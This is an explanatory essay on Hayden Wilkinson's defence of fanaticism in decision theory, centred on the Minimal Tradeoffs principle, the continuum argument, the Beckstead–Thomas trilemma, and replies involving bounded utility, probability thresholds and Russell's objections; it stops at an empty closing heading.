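# The Minimal Tradeoffs principle in Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

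## What is fanaticism, and what does Minimal Tradeoffs say?

In decision theory and the ethics of risk, fanaticism is the view that any probability, however tiny, of a vast enough good is better than a modest good for certain. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) argues for this view from several premises. The first is Minimal Tradeoffs, the principle that a large enough increase in a prize can always make up for a slightly lower chance of winning it.

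The paper opens with a case called Dyson's Wager. A donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first distributes bednets against malaria and would certainly prevent one death with the money. (The certainty is a simplification, but the price is roughly realistic by the estimates of the charity evaluator GiveWell.) The second does speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be ubiquitous in the far future of the universe and that the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed as a medium for computation. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, positronium could one day run the operations of human minds living blissful lives, without end. There is a minute chance that the research would succeed with this donation and fail without it, in which case the donation would bring infinitely many such lives into existence. The chance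 is supposed to be 1 in 10^100, and 10^100 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the donor picks the research, a person the bednets would have saved will die, and the donation will almost certainly achieve nothing.

### Lotteries, value and utility

Decision theorists treat each option as a lottery, which is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The bednets lottery has one outcome, and the research lottery has two. The probabilities can stand for the donor's own confidence or for what the evidence supports. Below, "value v with probability p" means that the lottery yields value v with probability p and value 0 otherwise.

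The expected value of a lottery is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under expected value theory, one lottery is better than another exactly when its expected value is higher. If each life has a value of 1, the bednets have an expected value of 1, while research that creates N lives with probability 10^-100 has an expected value of N × 10^-100, which exceeds 1 when N exceeds 10^100. If the bednets saved a billion people instead of one, N would only have to be a billion times larger. If the research could create infinitely many lives, as in the wager itself, it would have a higher expected value than saving any finite number of lives.

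For this arithmetic, Wilkinson assumes totalism, the view that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in all the lives that ever exist. Each further blissful life then adds as much as the one before, and the total has no upper limit. Totalism is not essential, though, because a similar wager arises on averageism, the view that an outcome's value is the average value of its lives. A population containing one blissful life that is long enough can have an average above any finite level.

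Value is also different from utility. Value is how good an outcome is, and utility is an increasing function of value. Expected utility theory ranks lotteries by their expected utility. If utility is the square root of value, saving four lives for certain has a utility of 2, while an even chance of saving nine has an expected utility of only 1.5, although its expected value is higher (4.5 against 4). Some utility functions also have an upper limit, and if that limit is low enough, expected utility theory no longer favours the research.

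### Fanaticism and two background principles

Stated exactly, Fanaticism is a claim about finite stakes:

- For any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, some finite value V is large enough that V with probability ε is better than v for certain.

Fanaticism lets us first fix a small probability of winning and a sure good, however unfavourable to the gamble, and only then look for a prize large enough to make the gamble better than the sure good. Accepting Fanaticism therefore doesn't commit anyone to a view about any particular prize.

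The claim is nevertheless stronger than the wager suggests, because the values work like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Comparisons between differences are meaningful, but the zero point and the size of the unit are conventions. An outcome with value 0 may contain billions of happy people, or enormous suffering. Fanaticism covers every case in which the differences in value between outcomes are in the right proportion.

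The term "fanaticism" is used differently across this literature. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, reserves it for the claim that any chance of an infinitely good outcome is better than any chance of a finitely good one, and calls the finite claim "recklessness". Beckstead and Thomas (2023) also use "recklessness" in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, where a footnote describes Wilkinson's fanaticism as nearly the same as recklessness.

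Wilkinson's argument also relies on two further principles, Transitivity and Stochastic Dominance. Transitivity is the principle that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Under Stochastic Dominance, lottery A is at least as good as lottery B if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and better if its chance is also higher for some level. A 10% chance of saving five people is thus better than a 10% chance of saving four or a 9% chance of saving five. Wilkinson finds Stochastic Dominance very hard to deny. Anyone who denies it must hold either that replacing an outcome with a better one can fail to improve a lottery, or that something besides values and probabilities matters.

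Stochastic Dominance allows considerable caution about risk, and it does not settle whether Fanaticism is true. Neither lottery dominates the other, because the safe lottery has the higher chance of reaching v (1 against ε) and the risky lottery has the higher chance of reaching V (ε against 0). But the principle does connect the finite claim to Dyson's Wager. If some finite V with probability ε is better than one life for certain, then infinitely many blissful lives with probability ε must be better still.

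### Earlier critics and three objections

Before 2022, most philosophers who discussed fanatical verdicts counted them against a theory. Nick Bostrom did so in 2009 for choices about one's own good, using Pascal's mugging, a case in which a stranger promises a fantastic reward in return for a wallet. Amanda Askell treated even a weak form of Fanaticism as a reason to reject a moral theory. Wilkinson counts Beckstead among these philosophers, although Beckstead also found serious problems with avoiding recklessness and offered no solution to the paradox. Riley Harris's *Summary*, a plain-language account of Wilkinson's paper, traces the complaint to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738.

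Others developed theories that avoid fanatical verdicts. In the eighteenth century, Jean le Rond d'Alembert and the Comte de Buffon proposed ignoring outcomes whose probability is small enough. Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019 in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people who maximise expected utility will, in some situations, very probably end up poor and near death for no good reason. The economist Kenneth Arrow recommended a utility function with an upper limit.

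Wilkinson introduced a draft of the paper in the forum post *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing*, and at the time knew of no philosopher who had explicitly defended Fanaticism in print. Blaise Pascal, Derek Parfit and Alan Hájek had accepted fanatical verdicts, but mostly because expected value theory required them.

The most persuasive objection to Fanaticism, and probably the simplest, is that it is too counterintuitive to be true. Wilkinson feels this intuition too but distrusts it, because people reason badly about low probabilities. Jurors in one study were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false positive as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000. Many respondents in another thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and in a third, subjects would pay nothing to insure against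 a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. If people so readily treat 1% as zero, their intuitions against Fanaticism deserve little weight. That seems partly right, but these mistakes concern probabilities vastly higher than 1 in 10^100, and someone who is wrong to ignore a 1% risk may still be right to ignore a far smaller one. The evidence also poses a problem for Wilkinson, because the appeal of Minimal Tradeoffs is itself an intuition about very small differences in probability.

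Nicholas Smith offered a more theoretical objection. Real agents have limited time and computing power, so they can't be required to assign exact probabilities to everything. Any decision rule must therefore tolerate a small margin of error, ε. Everyone agrees that agents may ignore outcomes with probability 0, so given this margin they may also ignore outcomes with a probability below ε. Wilkinson replies that this new rule must have a margin of error too. Agents may then ignore outcomes with a probability below 2ε, then below 3ε, and so on up to 1, so they may ignore everything.

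Tolerance also permits strange gambles. Suppose a 10% chance of some prize is better than a small sure gain. A tolerant rule would permit choosing a 0.1 − ε chance of the same prize, then a 0.1 − 2ε chance, and eventually a chance so small that even expected value theory would forbid the bet. These replies count against a fixed threshold like Buffon's. Smith prefers a threshold that, for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, lies below the probability of the least likely outcome, and that version is compatible with Fanaticism. The replies remove one reason for small-probability discounting but do not refute it.

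The remaining objection, from Monton, responds to a common argument for maximising expected value. Over a long enough run of independent repetitions, the average result of a lottery will almost certainly come close to its expected value, so maximising is a good policy in the long run. Monton replies that people live only once, and not for long, so nobody will face enough one-in-a-trillion gambles to have much prospect of winning one. Wilkinson accepts that this has force when only the agent's own life is at stake. But how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless agents, and if they all maximise expected value, even the long shots will eventually succeed.

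This is the weakest of the three replies. At odds of 1 in 10^100, a win would become likely only after something like 10^100 gambles, so Wilkinson appeals to the plausibility of a universe with infinitely many decision-makers. The long-run argument also requires the gambles to be independent. Dyson's Wager fits this requirement poorly, because its success depends on the structure of the universe, which is the same for every donor. Wilkinson claims only that the case against Fanaticism is shaky enough for the arguments in its favour to deserve consideration.

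### The Minimal Tradeoffs principle

The simplest of those arguments moves from a sure good to a very long shot through a series of small trades, each of which seems to be an improvement. Minimal Tradeoffs is the assumption that such trades are always available. Write (v, p) for the lottery that gives value v with probability p, and ≻ for "is better than". The principle is then:

- There is a number r, with 0 < r < 1, such that for every value v > 0 and every probability p > 0 there is a number r* for which (r* × v, r × p) ≻ (v, p).

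According to Minimal Tradeoffs, there is some fixed proportion by which we can cut the chance of success in any such lottery and still get a better lottery by increasing the prize enough. Wilkinson illustrates this with r = 0.999999, comparing one life saved for certain with a 0.999999 probability of saving 10^10 lives. Most people would think the second option better. If someone did not, we could replace 10^10 with a larger number, since the principle requires only that some number be large enough.

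The order of the choices is again essential. The factor r is chosen first and is the same for every lottery, while r* is chosen last and may depend on both v and p. The prize might have to grow tenfold at one point and by a factor of 10^100 at another. If r could also vary, the principle would be much weaker. The acceptable cuts in probability might then get smaller and smaller, with the chance of success falling from 1 to 3/4, then to 5/8, 9/16 and 17/32, approaching one half but never reaching it. A fixed r rules this out, because repeatedly multiplying any probability by the same number below 1 eventually brings it as close to zero as one likes.

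The principle is still far weaker than expected value theory. Minimal Tradeoffs requires only one workable r, which can be as close to 1 as its defender likes, and sets no limit on how large r* may have to be. Under expected value theory, every r between 0 and 1 works, and any r* greater than 1/r compensates. With r = 0.999999, for example, a prize larger by two parts in a million is enough.

Wilkinson's wording allows any real value v and any probability p, but both must be positive. If either is 0, both lotteries are certain to give value 0, so neither can be better than the other.

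The journal text also contains a slip in the principle, where the original lottery is given as the better of the two. The argument needs the lottery with the lower chance and the larger prize to be better. As printed, the principle is trivial, because when r* is set to 1 it amounts to the claim that a higher chance of a prize is better than a lower chance of the same prize. That already follows from Stochastic Dominance, and Fanaticism can't be derived from it. A forum reader had pointed out the reversal in a draft, and it also appears in the January 2021 version of Wilkinson's working paper *In defence of fanaticism* (2020). The PhilArchive manuscript of *In defence of fanaticism* has the lotteries in the intended order, and the discussion around the principle makes clear which order was meant.

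Wilkinson credits the argument to Beckstead's dissertation. Beckstead asks there whether, given "a small, fixed, proportional decrease in probability", a sufficiently improved payoff always makes the extra risk worth taking, and observes that anyone who always answers yes will end up making reckless choices. Wilkinson isolated the assumption behind this argument, Minimal Tradeoffs, and stated it exactly. Only the first of the paper's four arguments for Fanaticism relies on it, and Wilkinson considers the other three more compelling. Wilkinson also concedes that denying Minimal Tradeoffs has no obvious drawback beyond the clash with intuition.

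## How do small trades lead to fanaticism, and which trade can be refused?

Applying Minimal Tradeoffs repeatedly leads to Fanaticism. Wilkinson calls this the continuum argument, and its only other premises are Transitivity and Stochastic Dominance. Let v be any sure good above zero and ε any target probability, however small.

1. Start with v for certain, or (v, 1). By Minimal Tradeoffs, some payoff v₁ is large enough that (v₁, r) is better.
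2. Apply the principle again to (v₁, r), then to the result, and so on. After n trades the lottery is (vₙ, rⁿ), and each lottery in the sequence is better than the one before it.
3. Because r is fixed and below 1, rⁿ eventually falls below ε. This happens once n exceeds ln ε / ln r.
4. By Transitivity, (vₙ, rⁿ) is better than (v, 1).
5. The probability rⁿ will usually land a little below ε. By Stochastic Dominance, (vₙ, ε) is better than (vₙ, rⁿ), since it offers a higher chance of the same payoff. By Transitivity, (vₙ, ε) is therefore better than v for certain, which is what Fanaticism claims, with V = vₙ.

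The number of trades is finite, so V is finite. With r = 0.999999, about 20.7 million trades bring the probability down from certainty to one in a billion. Reaching the probability in Dyson's Wager, 1 in 10^100, takes about 230 million trades. If v is zero or negative, the conclusion needs no trades, because any positive payoff with probability ε dominates v.

### The devil's offers and the trilemma

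Beckstead and Thomas present the argument as a story. A dying person holds a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but its chance of working is less than 1 in 10^21, and the person dies that night. Each trade looked good because it multiplied the expected number of years by 9.99.

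From a general version of this case, Beckstead and Thomas derive a trilemma. Every theory of how to rank lotteries must have at least one of these properties:

- **Timidity.** However strictly we define a "slight" loss of probability, there is some payoff and some slight loss for which no increase in the payoff can make up.
- **Recklessness.** The theory implies Fanaticism, or something very close to it.
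- **Non-transitivity.** The ranking violates Transitivity.

A similar trilemma holds for bad outcomes. Someone who is reckless about suffering would rather have many years of it for certain than a tiny chance of sufficiently many more years. Beckstead and Thomas think their objections to timidity are especially strong here.

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) takes Transitivity for granted and calls the step from rejecting timidity to accepting Fanaticism "just math". An opponent of Fanaticism who keeps Transitivity must therefore refuse at least one trade.

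### Why the factor must be fixed

A reader of Wilkinson's forum draft objected that Minimal Tradeoffs is not minimal, because the same r has to work for every lottery. A weaker principle would require only that for each lottery there is a better one with a lower chance of success. Wilkinson replied with the sequence given earlier, in which the chance of success keeps falling but never reaches one half.

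The reader answered with a more exact version of the requirement. It considers, for each lottery, the lowest factor by which we could multiply the chance of success and still compensate with a larger payoff (strictly, the infimum of such factors). Minimal Tradeoffs holds exactly when all these lowest factors stay below a single number less than 1. The reader was right that a weaker principle is available, but it does not yield Fanaticism, as Wilkinson said.

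A footnote in Beckstead and Thomas shows that r can nevertheless vary with the probability. Their definition of a slight loss may be stricter at some probabilities than at others, as long as it is the same for all payoffs and every probability has an interval around it, extending to both sides, in which all probabilities count as close to it. Suppose a series of trades is closing in on one half. Once the probability is near enough, a drop to exactly one half counts as slight, and another slight drop takes it lower. No probability can act as a barrier, so finitely many trades lead from 1 down to any ε. (In mathematical terms, the interval from ε to 1 is compact.)

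The interval must extend to both sides of each probability. If we knew only that r had some value below 1 at each probability, an agent could accept trades entirely above or entirely below one half while refusing every trade that crossed it.

The proof would fail if r could vary with the payoff. Payoffs grow without limit along the chain, so the acceptable losses of probability could keep shrinking and their total might stay small, as happens when utility is bounded.

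### Utility without a ceiling

In expected utility theory, if we set the utility of value 0 at 0, the lottery (v, p) has expected utility p × u(v). Moving from (v, p) to (V, rp) is therefore an improvement exactly when r × u(V) is greater than u(v), whatever the probability p.

If utility has no ceiling, then for every r and every v there is a V large enough that r × u(V) is greater than u(v), so Minimal Tradeoffs is true. If utility has a ceiling U, then for any r below 1 we can choose a payoff v whose utility is at least r × U. No V can then make r × u(V) greater than u(v), so the principle fails for that r. Within expected utility theory, either every factor works or none does, so choosing the more modest r = 0.999999 instead of r = 0.5 makes no difference. Beckstead and Thomas give a matching result for their own terms, with timidity equivalent to a ceiling on utility and recklessness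 to the lack of one.

Deriving Fanaticism from Minimal Tradeoffs requires only one further axiom, Independence, rather than the whole of expected utility theory. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) lists Independence among the standard axioms behind that theory. Under Independence, if lottery X is better than lottery Y, then for any probability p above zero and any lottery Z, a chance p of X with Z otherwise is better than a chance p of Y with Z otherwise.

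If Fanaticism is true, then for any r between 0 and 1, there is some value V such that getting V with probability r is better than getting v for certain. Now suppose each of these options is available only with probability p, and the outcome otherwise has value 0. By Independence, the first is still better, so V with probability rp is better than v with probability p, as Minimal Tradeoffs says. The chain of trades shows that Minimal Tradeoffs also implies Fanaticism, so anyone who accepts Independence, Transitivity and Stochastic Dominance must accept both claims or neither.

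The argument still has some force. People can find one of two equivalent claims obvious and the other absurd, and a proof of the equivalence obliges them to change one of their views. But the proof doesn't show which view to change. For someone who accepts Independence, any reason to doubt Fanaticism is an equally good reason to doubt Minimal Tradeoffs.

Given Independence, this equivalence reduces the dispute to whether a one-in-a-million risk of losing a sure good is always worth taking for some larger payoff, however large the sure good is. Many people who believe in a ceiling would still accept the trade in Wilkinson's own example, where the sure good is a single life. They disagree with Wilkinson about sure goods that are already astronomical, and most people's intuitions about those are probably much weaker.

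### A worked example of a ceiling

Suppose, for illustration, that the utility of saving x lives is u(x) = x/(x + 1000), where 1,000 is chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. Utility always rises with the number of lives saved but never reaches 1. Whatever the current probability, cutting it is worth accepting for some larger payoff only if the proportional cut is smaller than the figure in the last column.

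| Lives at stake | Utility | Limit on acceptable cuts in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.909 | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.999999 | 1 in 1,000,001 |

At r = 0.999999, each trade cuts the probability by one part in a million, and such trades stop being worthwhile once the payoff reaches 999,999,000 lives. Someone who starts with 1,000 lives for certain and multiplies the number by ten at every step will accept six trades, reaching a billion lives with a probability of about 0.999994. No larger payoff would make a seventh trade worthwhile.

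A more patient trader could lower the probability further by accepting smaller increases, or smaller cuts, but never to 0.5. Saving 1,000 lives for certain has a utility of 0.5, and every accepted trade raises expected utility, so any lottery the trader accepts must have an expected utility above 0.5. Since no outcome has a utility of 1, a lottery that succeeds with probability p has an expected utility below p, so p must also be above 0.5. Some small cut is always acceptable, so the reader's weaker principle is true here, but Fanaticism is false.

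### The case for a ceiling

Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical of a ceiling on value but call it perhaps the most natural explanation for timidity. If a ticket already offers nearly as much good as any number of further years could provide, multiplying the years by ten adds almost nothing and doesn't justify even a small extra risk of death. Refusing the devil's offer seems unreasonable only if we assume that the longer life would be much better. They cite Bernard Williams for the classic defence of such a limit on the value of years in a single life.

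The number of lives saved is a harder case. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) argues that each further happy life must be worth as much as the last, because valuing it less would be morally arbitrary. A defender of the ceiling can agree and place the limit on utility instead of value. The billionth life is then as valuable as the first, but the prospect of saving it justifies taking less risk.

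There is also a formal argument for a ceiling on utility. Kosonen points out that the standard axiomatisations of expected utility theory require bounded utility, which makes bounded utility the orthodox view in decision theory. They require it because of lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. Without a ceiling, some of these lotteries have infinite expected utility, so even the slightest chance of playing one is better than any modest sure good. This violates the axiom of Continuity, which says that a gamble between an excellent outcome and a poor one is worse than a sure outcome in between if the chance of the excellent outcome is small enough.

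Russell shows that a similar oddity follows from Fanaticism itself. Fanaticism implies that there are payoffs V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on, such that a 1/4 chance of V₂ is better than V₁ for certain, a 1/8 chance of V₃ is better than V₂ for certain, and so on. Suppose a lottery gives V₁ with probability 1/2, V₂ with probability 1/4, V₃ with probability 1/8, and so on. By Stochastic Dominance, this lottery is better than each of those long shots alone, so it is better than every payoff it could yield. With bounded utility this can't happen, because an average of utilities cannot be higher than all of them.

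This argument is serious because it appeals to the same kind of orderly ranking that makes the continuum argument persuasive, but it is not conclusive. A fanatic can restrict the axioms to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, where unbounded utility satisfies them all, and accept strange results for infinite lotteries. Russell does not claim to know whether Fanaticism is true.

### Ignoring small probabilities

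Small-probability discounting breaks the chain of trades without limiting utility. An agent who ignores probabilities below some threshold accepts trades until one would lower the chance of success below that threshold, and refuses that trade however large the payoff. However close r is to 1, some probability above the threshold is close enough to it that multiplying by r gives a probability below it, so Minimal Tradeoffs is false on this view.

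Someone who discounts small probabilities refuses at a different point than someone with a ceiling on value. In the worked example, the tenfold trader stops while success is still almost certain, because the payoff is already so large. A discounter keeps trading, whatever the payoff, until the probability of success becomes small. At the threshold Bradley Monton suggested, 1 in 2 quadrillion, the devil's customer would accept 35,214 trades and refuse the next. At Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, the customer would stop after 9,205.

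When a lottery has many slightly different outcomes, each may fall below the probability threshold, so a rule that ignores every outcome below the threshold could ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas therefore formulate a version called tail discounting, in which a very good payoff is negligible if the chance of getting it or anything better is below the threshold. A matching rule covers very bad payoffs. Negligible payoffs are used only to break ties. Each of the devil's lotteries has a single prize, so the chain breaks at the same trade as before.

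Any exact threshold seems arbitrary, and it is hard to believe that one particular trade out of 50,000 is the bad one. Barrett replies that vague boundaries always look like this. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. Similarly, no slight cut ever seems to turn a serious probability into a negligible one, although some probabilities are clearly serious and others clearly negligible. Barrett therefore restricts the premise, so that a larger payoff can make up for a slight loss of probability as long as both probabilities are non-negligible. The chain then also needs the assumption that no step crosses the boundary, which is the faulty assumption in every paradox of the heap.

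The reply is a good explanation of why each trade looks attractive even if some are not. But it works only if "negligible" marks a real difference in how probabilities matter. Beckstead and Thomas observe that probability, unlike many of the scales on which heap-like puzzles arise, has a well-understood numerical structure with no natural division between high and low. Even if the boundary is vague, the discounter still needs a reason to think there is one.

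### Why ordinary caution is not enough

A general aversion to risk makes the required payoffs larger than under expected value theory, but it does not rule out the trades. In expected utility theory, risk aversion means that utility rises ever more slowly as payoffs grow, but it may still rise without limit. If the utility of x lives is the natural logarithm of 1 + x, a one-in-a-billion chance becomes better than one life for certain once the payoff reaches 2^1,000,000,000 lives, a number with about 300 million digits.

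Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory represents caution with a separate function, w, that transforms the probabilities. The lottery (V, p) is then worth w(p) × u(V). If w(p) is p², for example, a one-in-a-billion chance counts as one in 10^18, but the lottery still beats a sure payoff if its prize has more than 10^18 times the utility. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, w(p) is above zero whenever p is, so the theory avoids recklessness only if utility has a ceiling. The same reasoning applies to each trade, because the ratio between w(p) and w(rp) is always finite. An agent could let w be zero or infinitesimal for small probabilities, which is again small-probability discounting.

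### Giving up Transitivity

The remaining option is to accept that each of the devil's tickets is better than the one before, but deny that the last is better than the first. If the first ticket is also better than the last, as most people feel, the ranking is circular, and whichever of the 50,001 tickets the dying person ends up with, another one was better.

Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, notes that philosophers, among them John Broome, have often described Transitivity as a conceptual truth. If they are right, someone who ranks the tickets in a circle is no longer using "better" in its ordinary sense. Larry Temkin has defended non-transitive rankings at length, and Beckstead and Thomas leave open the option of rejecting Transitivity, although they are not drawn to it. Rejecting it may not be enough to avoid fanaticism, because, as Barrett, who also keeps Transitivity, observes, some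 other arguments for fanaticism don't rely on it.

Most opponents of Fanaticism, then, have to choose between a ceiling on utility and a probability threshold. Wilkinson describes denying Minimal Tradeoffs as believing in a threshold, possibly unknown or vague, where a payoff with a probability below it is never better than one with a probability above it, however large or small the payoffs are. This describes discounting better than bounded utility, since with a ceiling a low chance of a vast payoff can still be better than a high chance of a trivial one. Either way, intuition is the only obvious obstacle to refusing a trade, and Wilkinson grants that refusing may be less counterintuitive than Fanaticism.

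## Which costs more, refusing a trade or accepting fanaticism?

Opponents of Fanaticism could accept that refusing a trade seems odd, so Wilkinson uses three further arguments to try to show that every way of refusing has worse consequences. None of these arguments assumes Minimal Tradeoffs, but anyone who accepts them loses the main reason for denying it. Later work showed that Fanaticism has similar consequences.

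### Changes of scale and sudden jumps

Scale Independence is the principle that if lottery A is at least as good as lottery B, it remains so when we multiply every value in both by the same positive number. Bounded utility violates it. In the earlier example of a ceiling, saving x lives has utility x/(x + 1000). Saving 1,000 lives for certain has a utility of 0.5, while an even chance of saving 10,000 has an expected utility of 0.455, so the sure option is better. If we divide the numbers of lives by ten, the gamble is better, because saving 100 for certain has a utility of 0.091, while an even chance of saving 1,000 has an expected utility of 0.25.

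Wilkinson objects that each life adds the same value under totalism, so adding copies of the same lives shouldn't change the comparison. The earlier reply to Barrett works here too, since the ceiling can be on utility instead of value. Wilkinson's other objection is harder to answer. A ceiling needs a benchmark, such as the 1,000 in this function, but totalism provides no natural unit of value, so it is hard to see what could justify one benchmark over another.

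A probability threshold avoids the problem, because multiplying the payoffs doesn't change the probabilities. But it creates a sudden jump. Suppose that no prize with probability ε is better than a particular sure good v. By Scale Independence, the same holds for every smaller sure good. If some prize with probability ε were better than a smaller good, we could scale up both options and get a prize that beats v. So even a trivial sure good is at least as good as any prize with probability ε.

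However finely we space a list of probabilities from ε to 1, it must contain two neighbours such that no prize at the lower probability is better than any prize at the higher one. Otherwise a chain of trades would lead from 1 down to ε. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, a threshold view implies that creating 10^80 lives with a probability one trillionth of a percent below the threshold is no better than creating a single life with a probability two trillionths of a percent higher.

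Fanaticism also involves a jump, because an outcome with probability zero counts for nothing, while one with any positive probability may outweigh everything else. Wilkinson replies that impossible and possible outcomes differ in kind, which seems fair. That reply does not justify a jump between two nearly equal positive probabilities.

### The raffle

Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who refuses a trade must also refuse something that looks even better. Suppose a raffle has a 0.1 chance of producing a golden ticket, which would save 1,000 lives. A timid theory might rank this raffle at least as high as a 0.099 chance of saving any number of lives.

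A redesigned mechanism saves 10,000 lives but has a 1% failure rate, and it still saves 999 when it fails. The next version saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails. Each redesign multiplies the number of lives saved on success by ten and loses at most one life, in a case with a probability of only 0.001. After 1,000 redesigns, the mechanism saves 10^1003 lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise saves nobody. If every redesign is an improvement, then by Transitivity the last version is better than the first, and the timid theory is wrong.

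The timid theory must therefore reject at least one redesign. If the utility of saving x lives is x/(x + 1), for example, the first five redesigns are improvements but the sixth is not. The sixth redesign raises the main prize from 100 million lives to a billion, but this adds less expected utility than is lost by saving one fewer life in the failure case. An opponent of Minimal Tradeoffs may be comfortable refusing a 1% cut in probability, but it is much harder to say that a 0.099 chance of saving 900 million more people does not justify a 0.001 chance of saving one fewer.

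A ceiling on utility can produce similar results at ordinary probabilities. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life is very close to the ceiling. One option gives 10^10 happy years if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. The other gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra second of misery can then outweigh all the added happy years. Tail discounting avoids this result because neither outcome of a coin toss is improbable.

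### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit raised the original Egyptology objection against averageism. On that view, whether creating a person makes the world better depends on how good the lives of the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson argues that rejecting Fanaticism leads to the same kind of dependence, even under totalism.

The simplest case involves Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed value to every outcome of two lotteries does not change which is better. The function x/(x + 1000) violates this principle if x counts all the happy lives in history. With no other lives, 1,000 happy lives for certain are better than an even chance of 10,000 or none. If a million happy ancient Egyptians are added to every outcome, the gamble becomes better, because the utility curve is almost straight between 1,000,000 and 1,010,000. A donor would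 therefore have to find out how many happy people lived in the past before choosing a charity.

Bounded utility can also favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was excellent, but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If utility is bounded, a policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy was real may be better than one that helps everyone if it wasn't. If the past was excellent, utility is already near its upper bound, so helping everyone adds little.

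Keeping Background Independence does not solve the problem, because the value of past events may be uncertain. Call this uncertain value B, and suppose it is independent of the present choice between v for certain and V with probability ε. For any total value t, the chance of reaching at least t is:

- with the sure good, Pr(B ≥ t − v);
- with the gamble, (1 − ε) × Pr(B ≥ t) + ε × Pr(B ≥ t − V).

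Subtracting one from the other shows that the gamble has at least as high a chance of reaching t exactly when

ε × Pr(t − V ≤ B < t) ≥ Pr(t − v ≤ B < t).

The sure good brings the total up to t if the past fell short of t by no more than v. The gamble, if it wins, does so for any shortfall up to V, which is much larger. Under a normal distribution the inequality fails for very low t, because nearly all the probability below t lies just below it. If the tails of B fall off slowly enough, shortfalls up to V are so much more probable than shortfalls up to v that the inequality holds for every t. A Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, has this property if its scale is at least v/ε and V is large enough. If the choice is between saving one life for sure and a one-in-a-million chance of V, a scale of a million lives is sufficient.

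The gamble is then strictly better by Stochastic Dominance with B included, even if it is not better without B. (The journal text at one point calls the safe option dominant, which reverses the result.) The ranking therefore depends on how uncertain the agent is about ancient Egypt, which no present choice can affect.

The Indology argument adds the possibility of research. Let B be the value of events in the Indus Valley civilisation, a Bronze Age society that archaeologists know less about than Egypt. An agent who rejects Fanaticism but accepts Background Independence knows that, whatever value of B the research revealed, the gamble would turn out no better than the sure good. Yet until they do the research, they must judge the gamble strictly better, even though they are certain that the research would change their mind. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than Fanaticism.

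### Russell's reply

According to Russell, the general principles that make these arguments attractive count against Fanaticism. One of them is Separability, which extends Background Independence to uncertain backgrounds. Under Separability, adding the same background lottery to two options never changes which is better.

Beckstead and Thomas use a case of this kind. One gamble has a chance p of creating N lives, and another has a far smaller chance q of creating far fewer lives, n. The first is clearly better. Now suppose that n people will also exist in a distant galaxy in exactly the cases where the first gamble would succeed. Counting everyone, the choice is between N + n lives with probability p and n lives with the slightly higher probability p + q. By Separability, the first is still better, but a timid theory sometimes refuses this kind of trade.

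Separability, however, conflicts with Stochastic Dominance. Flip a fair coin until it lands heads, and let n be the number of flips. Lottery W creates 2^n happy lives, as in the St Petersburg game, a classic gamble with infinite expected value. Lotteries X and Y each have the same probabilities as W but one life fewer in every outcome, so they give one life with probability 1/2, three with probability 1/4, seven with probability 1/8, and so on. By Stochastic Dominance, W is better than X and better than Y. Russell then uses one extra coin to decide how the outcomes of X and Y line up:

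| Extra coin | W | X | Y | X + Y | W + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2^n | 1 | 2^(n+1) − 1 | 2^(n+1) | 2^(n+1) |
| Tails | 2^n | 2^(n+1) − 1 | 1 | 2^(n+1) | 2^(n+1) |

X and Y still have the right probabilities, but together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W. By Separability, W + W is better than X + W, because W is better than X. Likewise, X + W is better than X + Y. So W + W is better than X + Y, even though both create the same number of lives in every case. If only the number of happy lives matters, Separability and Stochastic Dominance cannot both be true.

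A version of Separability restricted to lotteries with finitely many outcomes avoids the contradiction and still supports Fanaticism. Russell doubts that anyone could justify the restriction, since the original idea was that an identical background is irrelevant however many outcomes it has. If distant galaxies sometimes matter, we should be less confident that they don't matter in the finite cases. But some confidence can remain, because the contradiction relies on infinite expected values, which the finite cases don't involve.

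The Indology argument has a more serious problem. It relies on a principle that Russell calls Negative Reflection: if, whatever the answer to some question, A would not be better than B, then A is not better than B now. Fanaticism implies that some lotteries are better than every payoff they could yield. Take two such lotteries, played independently, and make the payoffs of the second slightly higher. By Stochastic Dominance, the second is better. But whatever the second turns out to pay, the payoff will be finite, and playing the first lottery is better than that. By Negative Reflection, the second is therefore not better, which contradicts the result from Stochastic Dominance.

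Stochastic Dominance and Negative Reflection together therefore rule out Fanaticism, so an argument that uses both to establish it has inconsistent premises. Like the Indus Valley agent, the fanatic now holds a judgement that they would reverse whatever they discovered.

### Wilkinson's answer

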